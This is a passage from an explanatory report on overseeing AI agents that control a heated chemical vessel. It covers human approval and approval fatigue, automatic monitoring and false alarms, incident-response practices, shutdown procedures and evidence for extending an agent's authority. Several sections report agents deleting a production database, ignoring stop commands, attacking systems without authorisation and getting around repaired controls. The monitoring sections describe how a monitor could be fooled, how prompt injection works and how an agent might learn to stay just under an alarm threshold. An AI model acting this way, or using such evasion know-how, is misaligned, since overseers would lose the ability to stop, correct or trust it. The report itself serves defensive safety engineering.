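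The difference matters most when the operator is slow or distracted. If the agent needs approval, its command does not run until the operator answers, so the vessel stays as it was. That is usually safe, unless the agent was asking to turn the heat down. If the operator only watches, a dangerous command takes effect unless the operator intervenes. A review comes too late to prevent a first accident, but it can lead somebody to undo a reversible action or stop the agent from repeating a mistake.

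### How long a person takes

Suppose the agent makes an error and the vessel starts heating by 2 °C a minute. An operator who is watching has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The vessel then takes its usual 3 minutes to respond.

| Step | On the vessel | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator hears the alarm and turns to the vessel's display | 2 min |
| Understanding | The operator compares thermometers to find out whether the heating or a sensor is at fault | 4 min |
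| Deciding | The operator chooses between lowering the target and cutting the heat | 2 min |
| Acting | The operator walks to the panel and cuts the heat | 2 min |
| Process delay | The contents keep warming | 3 min |
| **Total** | | **13 min** |

The margin formula then limits the agent's authority to 180 − (2 × 13) − 1 = 153 °C, compared with 173 °C when equipment responds automatically. Each minute of human response lowers the limit by 2 °C. If a clearer display halved the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation, the limit would rise to 157 °C.

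The cost depends on how fast the process can go wrong:

| Fastest rise | Limit with a 10-minute human response | Limit with an automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C/min | 172.5 °C | 177.5 °C |
| 1 °C/min | 166 °C | 176 °C |
| 2 °C/min | 153 °C | 173 °C |
| 4 °C/min | 127 °C | 167 °C |

If the product needs 165 °C, the owner can rely on a person to stop the agent only if the contents cannot heat faster than about 1 °C a minute.

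The 10 minutes must also be long enough for 9 in 10 operator responses, because the original accident calculation assumed that the operator fails 1 time in 10. If 10 minutes were the median response time, the operator would be late half the time, and the accident rate would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, five times the original figure.

Some agents act too fast for a supervisor to stop them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 failures from two public databases of AI incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another, a user saw an agent mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. The user had noticed, understood and decided in time, but the stop command failed because it depended on the agent to obey it. The vessel's operator needs a switch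 that cuts the heat even if the agent ignores messages.

Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types both where a person took part in every step and where the agent worked largely alone. This is a reason not to assume that closer human involvement eliminates a type of failure. Their counts cover only reported failures, so they don't measure how common each type is in use.

### How many decisions fit into a shift

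An agent that adjusts one vessel every five minutes makes 144 proposals in a 12-hour shift. An operator who approves proposals for eight or nine such vessels would receive about 1,200. At 40 seconds each, checking them would take about 13.3 hours, which is longer than the shift even without breaks or other duties.

If the operator insists on spending 40 seconds on each proposal, the queue grows by one proposal every six minutes. By the end of the shift, 120 proposals are waiting, and the newest will wait 80 minutes for an answer. A request to reduce the heat would wait in the same queue, which is another reason to let the agent lower the target without asking.

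The operator could instead hurry. Covering the whole list in one shift allows 36 seconds per proposal, slightly less than the 40 needed for a proper check, but few operators can spend an entire shift on approvals. With half the shift available, the operator has 18 seconds for each proposal, or can check 540 properly and leave the other 660 unchecked.

### Approval fatigue

A supervisor who has enough time for each decision may still not pay attention to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for users facing so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best figures on it come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command.

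According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether people were reading the requests required planting a dangerous one.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

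The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were low from the start.

The study also provides a rare measurement of whether a person is an independent layer of protection. The automated check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and human testers refused only 6 of those, or 5%. Of the 937 that the check blocked, they refused 137, or 15%. The testers therefore did worst on the commands where a second layer was most needed. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes they are independent, predicts that about 100 commands would get past both layers, but 110 did. The difference is small here because the testers caught so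 few commands, and it could matter much more with better reviewers.

Suppose the vessel's agent proposes a dangerous heating command once a month. A reviewer as alert as the testers would stop 13.6% of these commands and let through about ten a year. To keep overheating from this cause below 0.1 times a year, the reviewer would have to miss fewer than 1 in 120. A trained operator who knows the vessel should do much better than the testers, but would probably still find it hard to catch more than 99% of dangerous commands among thousands of harmless ones.

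People also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If the vessel's operators waived approval a quarter of the time, even a reviewer who never made a mistake would miss a quarter of the dangerous commands.

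Users seem to take larger requests more seriously. They reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons of taste, so the difference doesn't prove that they find more errors. It still suggests asking the vessel's operator to approve one heating recipe for the batch and using enforced limits to constrain the small adjustments within it.

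### From approving to watching

As people gain experience with an agent, many stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey and interview study of software practitioners, 40.2% of respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee thought following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

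Experienced users may still be supervising, since Anthropic found that they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and that effective supervision requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

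That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of a caught error. In a sample of interruptions that Claude sorted by reason, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The data do not show how many harmful actions finished before anyone interrupted. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice and understand a problem.

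People also tend to monitor automation less carefully when it has been reliable, a problem called automation complacency. Wang and colleagues cite the fatal trip of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. His hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes. He may have been watching the road, but he was poorly placed to take over.

Operator complacency can cancel much of the benefit of a more reliable agent. Suppose an agent makes 12 dangerous errors a year and the operator misses 1 in 10, so that 1.2 get through. A new version makes only a tenth as many errors, or 1.2 a year. If the operator relaxes and now misses half of them, 0.6 a year get through, which is only a twofold improvement.

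### Reviewing finished work

Review removes the time pressure, but people still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it and question the agent for as long as they liked.

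Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result, or 39%. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed, so an owner cannot find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide, since reviewers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring supervision in a control room by the number of screens opened or buttons pressed could therefore reward less effective operators.

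A visible failure made people more alert, though apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose code had openly failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the drop fits the Anthropic result and suggests that an annual training day on agent errors would not keep an operator alert for a year.

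Better displays may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people accepted wrong results even though the agent listed its steps at length. In a task to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

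*From Review to Reuse* (2026) has a more encouraging result. On every task, people were more often right about whether an agent had succeeded when they saw its work as a workflow than when they saw a chat log, although the size of the difference varied. Yet in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people found fewer errors with a flowchart than with two other summaries. The findings may be compatible, because a chat log is easy to improve on. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also noticed that people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent's tidy account of how it adjusted the vessel could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

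None of these participants was a plant operator, and nobody could get hurt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on human oversight of AI as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Trained operators know their process far better than these volunteers knew their tasks. But they work 12-hour shifts rather than one-hour sessions, and may go months without seeing a dangerous proposal. The experiments are good evidence that a person's presence does not guarantee detection, but they can't establish the miss rate for the vessel.

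### The case for keeping a person

People can notice hazards that nobody specified, an ability that no limit or fallback described so far can replace. An operator who has seen a reaction go wrong while the stirrer was stopped would object to a plan to switch it off, even if the validator had passed the plan. The operator might also hear the stirrer straining or smell a leak that no sensor measures.

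Responsibility is another argument for human supervision. According to CISA, humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. An operator can refuse a command, explain the refusal to an investigator and face consequences for carelessness, none of which applies to software. Laws on human oversight are also written on the assumption that there is somebody to hold to account.

A supervisor who lacks time or information is responsible in name only. If an operator receives 1,200 proposals in a shift and number 900 injures somebody, the record will contain a qualified person's approval, even though that person had less than a minute to decide and perhaps only the agent's own summary to rely on. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual lists of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". The person who could have prevented the injury is whoever gave one operator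 nine vessels and no other source of information, so that decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as the approval.

A stronger argument for human supervision is that it keeps operators skilled, but this holds only if they still do some of the real work. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. CISA counts keeping people trained for emergencies among the benefits of human oversight, but operators who only press "approve" do not stay practised at heating a vessel by hand.

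In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense because being able to do a job helps people find faults in someone else's work. If an agent took over all the heating, its supervisor would gradually lose the knowledge needed to catch its mistakes, and new operators might never acquire it.

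If the loss of practice raised the operator's chance of missing the alarm from 0.1 to 0.3, the vessel's accident rate would triple. The owner could prevent some of the loss of practice by having operators run the vessel by hand on regular shifts, much as the agent and the ordinary controls alternated days in Google's cooling trials. The vessel overheats only once in ten years, so operators need drills to practise responding to it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions. Their position paper does not test whether these measures work with agents.

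The system could create such a pause by asking the operator for a heating target before showing the agent's. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so the order should matter. Asking first would also take longer, so it is practical for one recipe per batch but not for 1,200 adjustments.

### Where supervision works

Approval works best for a few decisions that are important enough to interrupt the operator. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the share were the same on the plant, the operator would have about ten irreversible actions to approve in a shift of 1,200 actions. At five minutes each, that would take less than an hour. The share on a chemical plant is probably higher, because a reaction can't be restored from a backup. Despite its testers' poor results, Anthropic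 recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is reasonable if such changes are rare.

A human supervisor can stop a bad action in time only if the process changes slowly. A storage tank that warms by at most 0.1 °C a minute would warm by at most 1.3 °C during the operator's 10 minutes and the 3 minutes that follow. On the heated vessel, the automatic fallback has to handle the first minutes, and the operator's job is to find out why the takeover happened.

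Review afterwards is enough when somebody can undo the action before it does harm. An operator who checks the agent's log every hour can correct a batch that is slightly too cool, but cannot undo a double dose of reagent. The owner can therefore work out how long each permitted action stays reversible, and set the interval between reviews to less than the shortest of those times. Any action that would become irreversible before the next review needs approval beforehand or an automatic block.

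In all three forms, the supervisor needs information that doesn't come from the agent. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed that it had added two. CISA likewise warns that plant operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it. The vessel's operator should have a thermometer that the agent can neither read nor calibrate, shown on a display that the agent cannot write to, and should check it before reading the agent's explanation.

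## Can automatic monitoring detect and stop a bad action in time?

The vessel's operator may need ten minutes to respond to a problem and becomes less attentive with every harmless request. A monitoring program can check each action within seconds and doesn't get tired. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). He attributed this to the volume of records.

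### Process, actions and stated reasoning

A process monitor reads temperatures, pressures and flows. It works the same way whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed a malicious instruction or had nothing to do with the problem. The monitor that hands the vessel to the fallback at 173 °C is a process monitor. Process monitors can react only to physical changes, so they would not detect an agent disabling the shutdown system, because the temperature would stay normal.

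An action monitor reads the agent's commands, file changes and logins, so it can raise an alarm before the contents warm up. But it covers only the channels someone has connected to it, and a normal-looking command can still be wrong in the circumstances. Ordinary security software is a poor substitute because it treats a valid command from a valid account as normal work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that network, device and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by an agent.

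Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, and searching this text automatically for signs of trouble can give the earliest warning. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face remarked in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. However, the text can omit what led to an action, and in 2026 developers reported that stated reasoning had become a less dependable signal. It can also be wrong. Claude Mythos 5 concluded in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation, and any monitor that accepted this as true would have treated its actions as harmless. The vessel's owner should therefore set the monitor to raise an alarm when the reasoning is worrying, but should never allow an alarm to be cancelled because the reasoning is reassuring.

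| What goes wrong | Process monitor | Action monitor | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent raises the heating target from 120 °C to 178 °C | Detects it once the contents warm | Detects it at once | May detect it beforehand |
| Agent disables the shutdown system | Misses it | Detects it if connected to that system | May detect it beforehand |
| Agent overheats the vessel because its thermometer reads too low | Detects it with a separate thermometer | Probably misses it | Probably misses it, since the reasoning fits the reading |
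| Agent works through an engineer's account | Misses it unless the process changes | Misses it if it follows only the agent's own account | May detect it beforehand |

### Detecting and stopping before harm

A monitor prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to stop < time to harm.

Suppose an error by the agent makes the vessel warm by 2 °C a minute, starting at 165 °C. The contents will reach 180 °C in 7.5 minutes, and after that only the shutdown system is left. The contents keep warming for 3 minutes after the heat is cut, so there are 4.5 minutes to detect the error and cut the heat.

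| Arrangement | Time to detect | Time to stop | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program reads each command and hands over to the fallback | 5 s | 3 min | About 3 min | Yes |
| Relay hands over at 173 °C | 4 min | 3 min | 7 min | Yes |
| Program reads the log every five minutes and hands over | Up to 5 min | 3 min | Up to 8 min | In 9 cases out of 10 |
| Program reads each command and alerts the operator | 5 s | 13 min | About 13 min | No |

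The relay has half a minute to spare, which allows for a thermometer that reads 1 °C too low. The first and last rows use the same detector, but it is useless in the last row because a person has to respond. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

Some actions leave no time to intervene. Once a second dose of reagent is in the vessel, an alarm can only help people limit the damage, so the check has to come before the pump starts. By contrast, a disabled shutdown system does no harm until the vessel next overheats, which may take years. A program that compares the system's settings with the approved ones every night would be fast enough for most purposes. It would cut the fault's duration from 54 days, as in the Medicare case, to one day at most, and the chance of an accident during the fault from about 0.0015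 to less than 0.00003.

### Why most alarms are false

Speed is of little use if nobody believes the alarm. Suppose a plant has 35 vessels like this one, and agents adjust each of them every five minutes. That makes about 10,000 actions a day. If 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, the plant gets one harmful action every ten days. An action monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. Each day it produces

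- 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms, and
- 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.095 true alarms, or one in about 10.5 days.

An operator would therefore deal with more than 1,000 false alarms for each true one. This is known as the base-rate problem, and it arises because harmful actions are rare. For even half of the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to flag only about 1 harmless action in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than it does.

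Examining 100 alarms a day at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. Monitors of this kind usually give each action a score and raise an alarm above some threshold. Suppose raising the threshold reduces the false alarms to 10 a day but also reduces detection to 70%. Operators may be right to prefer this, because if they had time to examine only half of the original alarms, they would stop at most 47.5% of harmful actions, even though the monitor detected 95%.

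The vessels would still be less safe than the 95% figure suggests. Each vessel's agent makes about 105,000 adjustments a year, of which about one is harmful. If every harmful adjustment that gets through overheats the vessel, the low-threshold monitor would allow 0.05 overheatings per vessel a year, provided that somebody acted on every alarm. The high-threshold monitor would allow 0.32, over three times the accident target's limit of 0.1 from all causes.

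A second check can reduce false alarms with a smaller loss of detection. Suppose another program examines whatever the first one flags, and it also detects 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the two programs' errors are independent, the operators receive about one false alarm a day, and the pair still detects 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of harmful actions.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions detected | False alarms a day | False alarms per true one | Overheatings per vessel a year |
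|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, low threshold | 95% | 100 | 1,050 | 0.05 |
| One check, high threshold | 70% | 10 | 140 | 0.32 |
| Alarm only if two checks agree | 90% | 1 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Alarm if either of two checks objects | 99.75% | 199 | 2,000 | 0.003 |

Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alarm uses up the whole overheating allowance, so it would suit a plant that has another safeguard behind the monitor. Raising an alarm when either check triggers is much safer in theory, but it works only if somebody can deal with 199 alarms a day.

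All these figures for two checks assume that the checks make errors independently. Two copies of one language model would tend to flag the same harmless actions, so the second would remove few false alarms. They would also tend to miss the same harmful actions. A better second check is a program that uses different evidence from the action monitor, such as a simulation that starts from a separate thermometer's reading and calculates how hot each flagged command would make the vessel.

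How much a false alarm disrupts the plant also depends on what it triggers. If each one shut down the agent concerned, agents would stop 100 times a day across the plant, or about three times a day on each vessel. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that people who can't observe what an AI system is doing may respond to an incident by suspending far too much. On the vessel, the first alarm could instead hold the command for a few seconds while the second check runs. Holding a request for more heat causes almost no disruption. If the second check also flags the command, the fallback takes over and the operator gets an alarm that deserves attention.

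Another way to avoid the base-rate problem is to watch for something that almost never happens during harmless work. Security engineers plant decoys, called canaries, such as a password that no task requires. The vessel's owner could add a dummy setting, labelled as the shutdown limit but connected to no equipment. Since the heating agent has no reason to change it, almost any attempt would be worth investigating. The decoy would not detect an agent that does damage through the one setting it is allowed to change.

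### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do not act as intended. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

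The document's definition of a control incident covers significant uninstructed actions that break explicit or implicit limits on an agent's task or on human oversight, even if nobody is harmed. If the heating agent used an engineer's account to raise its own temperature ceiling, that would probably be a control incident even if the vessel stayed cool.

Near-misses are a separate category of events that did not become control incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. An attempt to raise the ceiling would probably qualify if it failed because the account's password had expired. Recording near-misses is especially valuable at a plant, because accidents are too rare to reveal most weaknesses.

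The passage most relevant to plant owners is a footnote that cites agents manipulating physical actuators in unauthorised ways as an example of a control incident outside computer security. Actuators are the valves, pumps and heaters that act on a process, so an agent that opened a cooling valve against its limits could cause a control incident without breaking into any computer system.

The agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and this applies to the monitor too. The National Law Review explains that agents should have no access to monitoring processes or logs, and that operators should treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. If the monitor is a language model, an agent could influence its decision by writing that the safety office has approved a command. Another recommended practice is red-teaming the monitors, which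 means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses.

Johnson says the document cautions against relying solely on AI to monitor AI, but the sentence he quotes in support is about using both people and AI systems to test controls before deployment. The advice would still be sensible, because the benefit of a second check depends heavily on whether it makes different errors from the first.

A monitor may also stop working. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages, tampering and unintended activity by the agent. On the vessel, the monitor could send the relay a signal every ten seconds, and the relay could hand control to the fallback after three missed signals. The agent would then run unmonitored for half a minute at most. Without such a rule, an agent that crashed the monitor by flooding it with commands would remove the safeguard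 when it was needed. The drawback is that the batch would be interrupted whenever the monitor lost power.

### Who is left out

The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the outsiders whom agents have harmed. According to the article, about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices do tell developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not the final target. But they offer little guidance to, for example, a town waterworks that finds someone else's agent in its network.

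The article also objects that the document's monitoring practice covers the model, its supporting software, the host computer and the network, but not the credentials through which a deployed agent acts. This is the stronger objection for a plant, because the heater's controller can keep its own record of which account changed the target and when, and the agent does not write that record. However, a company that sells security monitoring has an interest in making this objection. The workshop's finding about identity monitoring also shows that the benefit is limited, since a login record would expose an agent that borrowed an engineer's account but not one that misused its own permission to set the heating.

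The definition of a control incident also excludes prompt injection, in which an agent follows a malicious instruction planted in something it reads, because the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. This exclusion makes sense for research into why agents depart from their instructions, but the owner's monitoring and stopping procedures should cover prompt injection too, because a target of 178 °C is equally dangerous for the vessel whether the agent misjudged the batch or obeyed a line hidden in a maintenance report.

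### What it takes to stop an agent

Closing the agent's program is only part of stopping it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that even a convincing instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools. On the vessel, a complete stop has four parts:

1. **Hand over the process.** The relay gives the heater to the fallback, which takes the vessel to the safe state its designers chose. This comes first because an agent that loses access leaves its last heating target in force.
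2. **Revoke the credentials.** They include passwords, keys and access tokens, which may stay valid after the program has closed, and any account the agent borrowed.
3. **Cancel queued and delegated work.** Suppose the agent scheduled a target of 175 °C for two in the morning. If the operator stops the agent at ten in the evening and returns the heater to its ordinary controller at one, the queued command will still run an hour later.
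4. **Preserve the logs.** The agent must have been unable to edit them from the start, because protecting them after the incident is too late.

NIST's workshop concluded that isolating one computer may not stop an agent, since it can work through several tools and connected services. If the agent has already asked another program to order a chemical or reduce the cooling water, that work continues after the agent is isolated. The owner can prepare by listing every account and service the agent uses and what would happen if each were cut off. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) draws on the work of Amazon's cloud incident team and finds that the customers who responded fastest to incidents involving AI had prepared better, rather than bought more tools or hired bigger teams.

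The practices recommend keeping time-stamped logs of the agent's steps, reasoning and tool use, and of the requests that the system refused. Investigators could then see, for instance, that the agent had tried the alarm settings three times before it found another route. They can't count on recreating the incident by running the agent again, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. TechRadar's article adds that companies often delete logs after 90 days, while Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May 2026.

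Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which the security team detects an intruder, but the analyst does not know who may approve disabling the account. At OpenAI in June, responders also understood the alert but let the run continue. With 4.5 minutes available on the vessel, a call to the plant manager could take all of that time, so the shift operator should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, and the automatic handover should not require permission.

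A shutdown switch held by the AI's supplier is a poor substitute for the plant's own safeguards. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services and that it is unclear whether the supplier or the customer should decide. A supplier cannot know that a reaction is half finished or that a town's chlorine dosing depends on the model. If the supplier can switch the agent off remotely, the plant has to plan for losing the agent that way, and the fallback should take over as soon as the agent's signal disappears.

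Only a drill can give convincing evidence that all this works. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes giving an agent several harmless simulated changes, some of them queued, and withdrawing its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the credentials have stopped working and the queued and delegated tasks have stopped. If several agents share the plant, the drill should stop them together, because one may be able to finish another's work. The owner could run the drill on the vessel with water at a harmless temperature and time each part. The formula's time-to-stop term should use these measurements, because without them it is a guess.

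### Before the agent restarts

Once the vessel is safe, there will be pressure to resume production. The practices advise rebuilding the system from known-good versions and repairing whatever weakness the agent used. Before the restart, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. Senior leaders should let the agent resume only if they are satisfied with the risk, and the operator should record the remaining risk.

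One of these tests is to replay the incident and check that the strengthened controls would now catch it. On the vessel, engineers could disconnect the heater and feed the recorded commands and temperatures to the monitor. If the monitor still takes five minutes to raise its alarm, the repair has not worked, because the 4.5 minutes have already passed.

Passing the replay proves only that the monitor would catch the same incident again, and OpenAI's agents took only a day to get around the July repairs. The engineers should therefore vary the recording, for example by raising the temperature more slowly, splitting one large command into ten small ones or sending the command from a different account. They also need to replay a few weeks of ordinary operation, because a monitor made stricter after an incident may catch every variation but also raise 300 false alarms a day.

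Retraining the agent after an incident can reinforce the bad behaviour or make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Under the practices, developers should design recovery from training incidents to avoid both. If a supplier trained the heating agent simply to avoid alarms, the agent might learn to keep its commands just below the monitor's threshold. The owner could then easily mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

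## What evidence justifies giving an agent more authority or taking it away?

A restart after an incident gives an agent back the authority it had before. To decide whether to give it more, the owner needs a record of its performance. One such record, from a Japanese chemical plant, is unusually full because it follows an AI controller from a simulator to permanent control of a distillation column.

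### From simulator to routine use at ENEOS Materials

The plant, in Yokkaichi, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The column separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. It has to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and rain or a sudden change in temperature can upset the balance. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, supported the article's publication.

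The project began in August 2020, and the controller's authority grew in stages:

1. Yokogawa built a simulation of the column, and the program learned to control it by trial and error. This took about 30 trials.
2. Engineers checked the program's choices against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they returned it to training.
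3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed those they accepted into the plant's control system.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the program moved the valves itself for 35 days, or 840 hours.
5. After a maintenance shutdown it resumed direct control, and by March 2023 the trial had lasted almost a year.
6. ENEOS then formally adopted it. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, said it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

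In the supervised trial, the program had authority only to advise. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the project at about that stage. The program's designers restricted its output to the equipment's safe operating range. They trained it on simulated data but tested it on a year of data from the real column.

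Those limits stayed in place when the AI took control. According to a press release from Yokogawa (2022), the plant kept its existing interlocks and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. Sakura's principle was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say the AI works within 5% either side of the target level.

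ENEOS decided beforehand that the trial had to last at least 30 days to count as a success, a Yokogawa vice president says in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. That was good practice, because an owner who picks the end date afterwards can stop when the results look good. The run ended only because annual maintenance was due. Operators never took over manually, and no product fell outside specification.

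During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They should not have needed to ask. A run without takeovers may therefore mean that the controller was good or that worried operators held back.

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year and used 40% less steam than manual control. That saving applies only to the steam used to keep the liquid level steady, not to the plant's whole energy use. All these figures come from the plant and its supplier, which both benefit from reporting success. One member of staff put the model's reliability at 100%, which no finite run can establish.

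### A controller with two valves

The column's controller has a much narrower job than a language-model agent does. It reads process measurements and sets two valves. Engineers can list everything it may output and confine each value to a range. It has no tools for writing programs or logging in to another computer, and it doesn't read documents in which someone could hide an instruction.

The safety requirements for a reinforcement learning controller with a narrow task are easy to write down. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing assurance method to such controllers and tests it on a simulated vehicle, which had to reach a goal without running out of energy, staying too long in unsafe zones or hitting an obstacle. A comparable list for an agent that can use engineering software would have to cover everything the software can do.

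A language-model agent's behaviour can also depend on the wording of a request or on events hours earlier in the same task. The controller's four good years on the column are therefore hardly any evidence of how a language model would behave on the heated vessel. The vessel's owner can copy the procedure but has to collect new evidence.

### What trouble-free running proves

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of *n* patients suffers a given adverse event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/*n*.

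The rule works for running hours too. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The upper bound is the rate at which so long a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Running time without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 1 in 280 hours, or about 31 a year |
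| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |

The vessel may overheat at most 0.1 times a year, so the owner would need 30 years of operation without overheating to show from operation alone that it meets this limit. If the vessel overheated once during the test, the total would rise to about 47 years.

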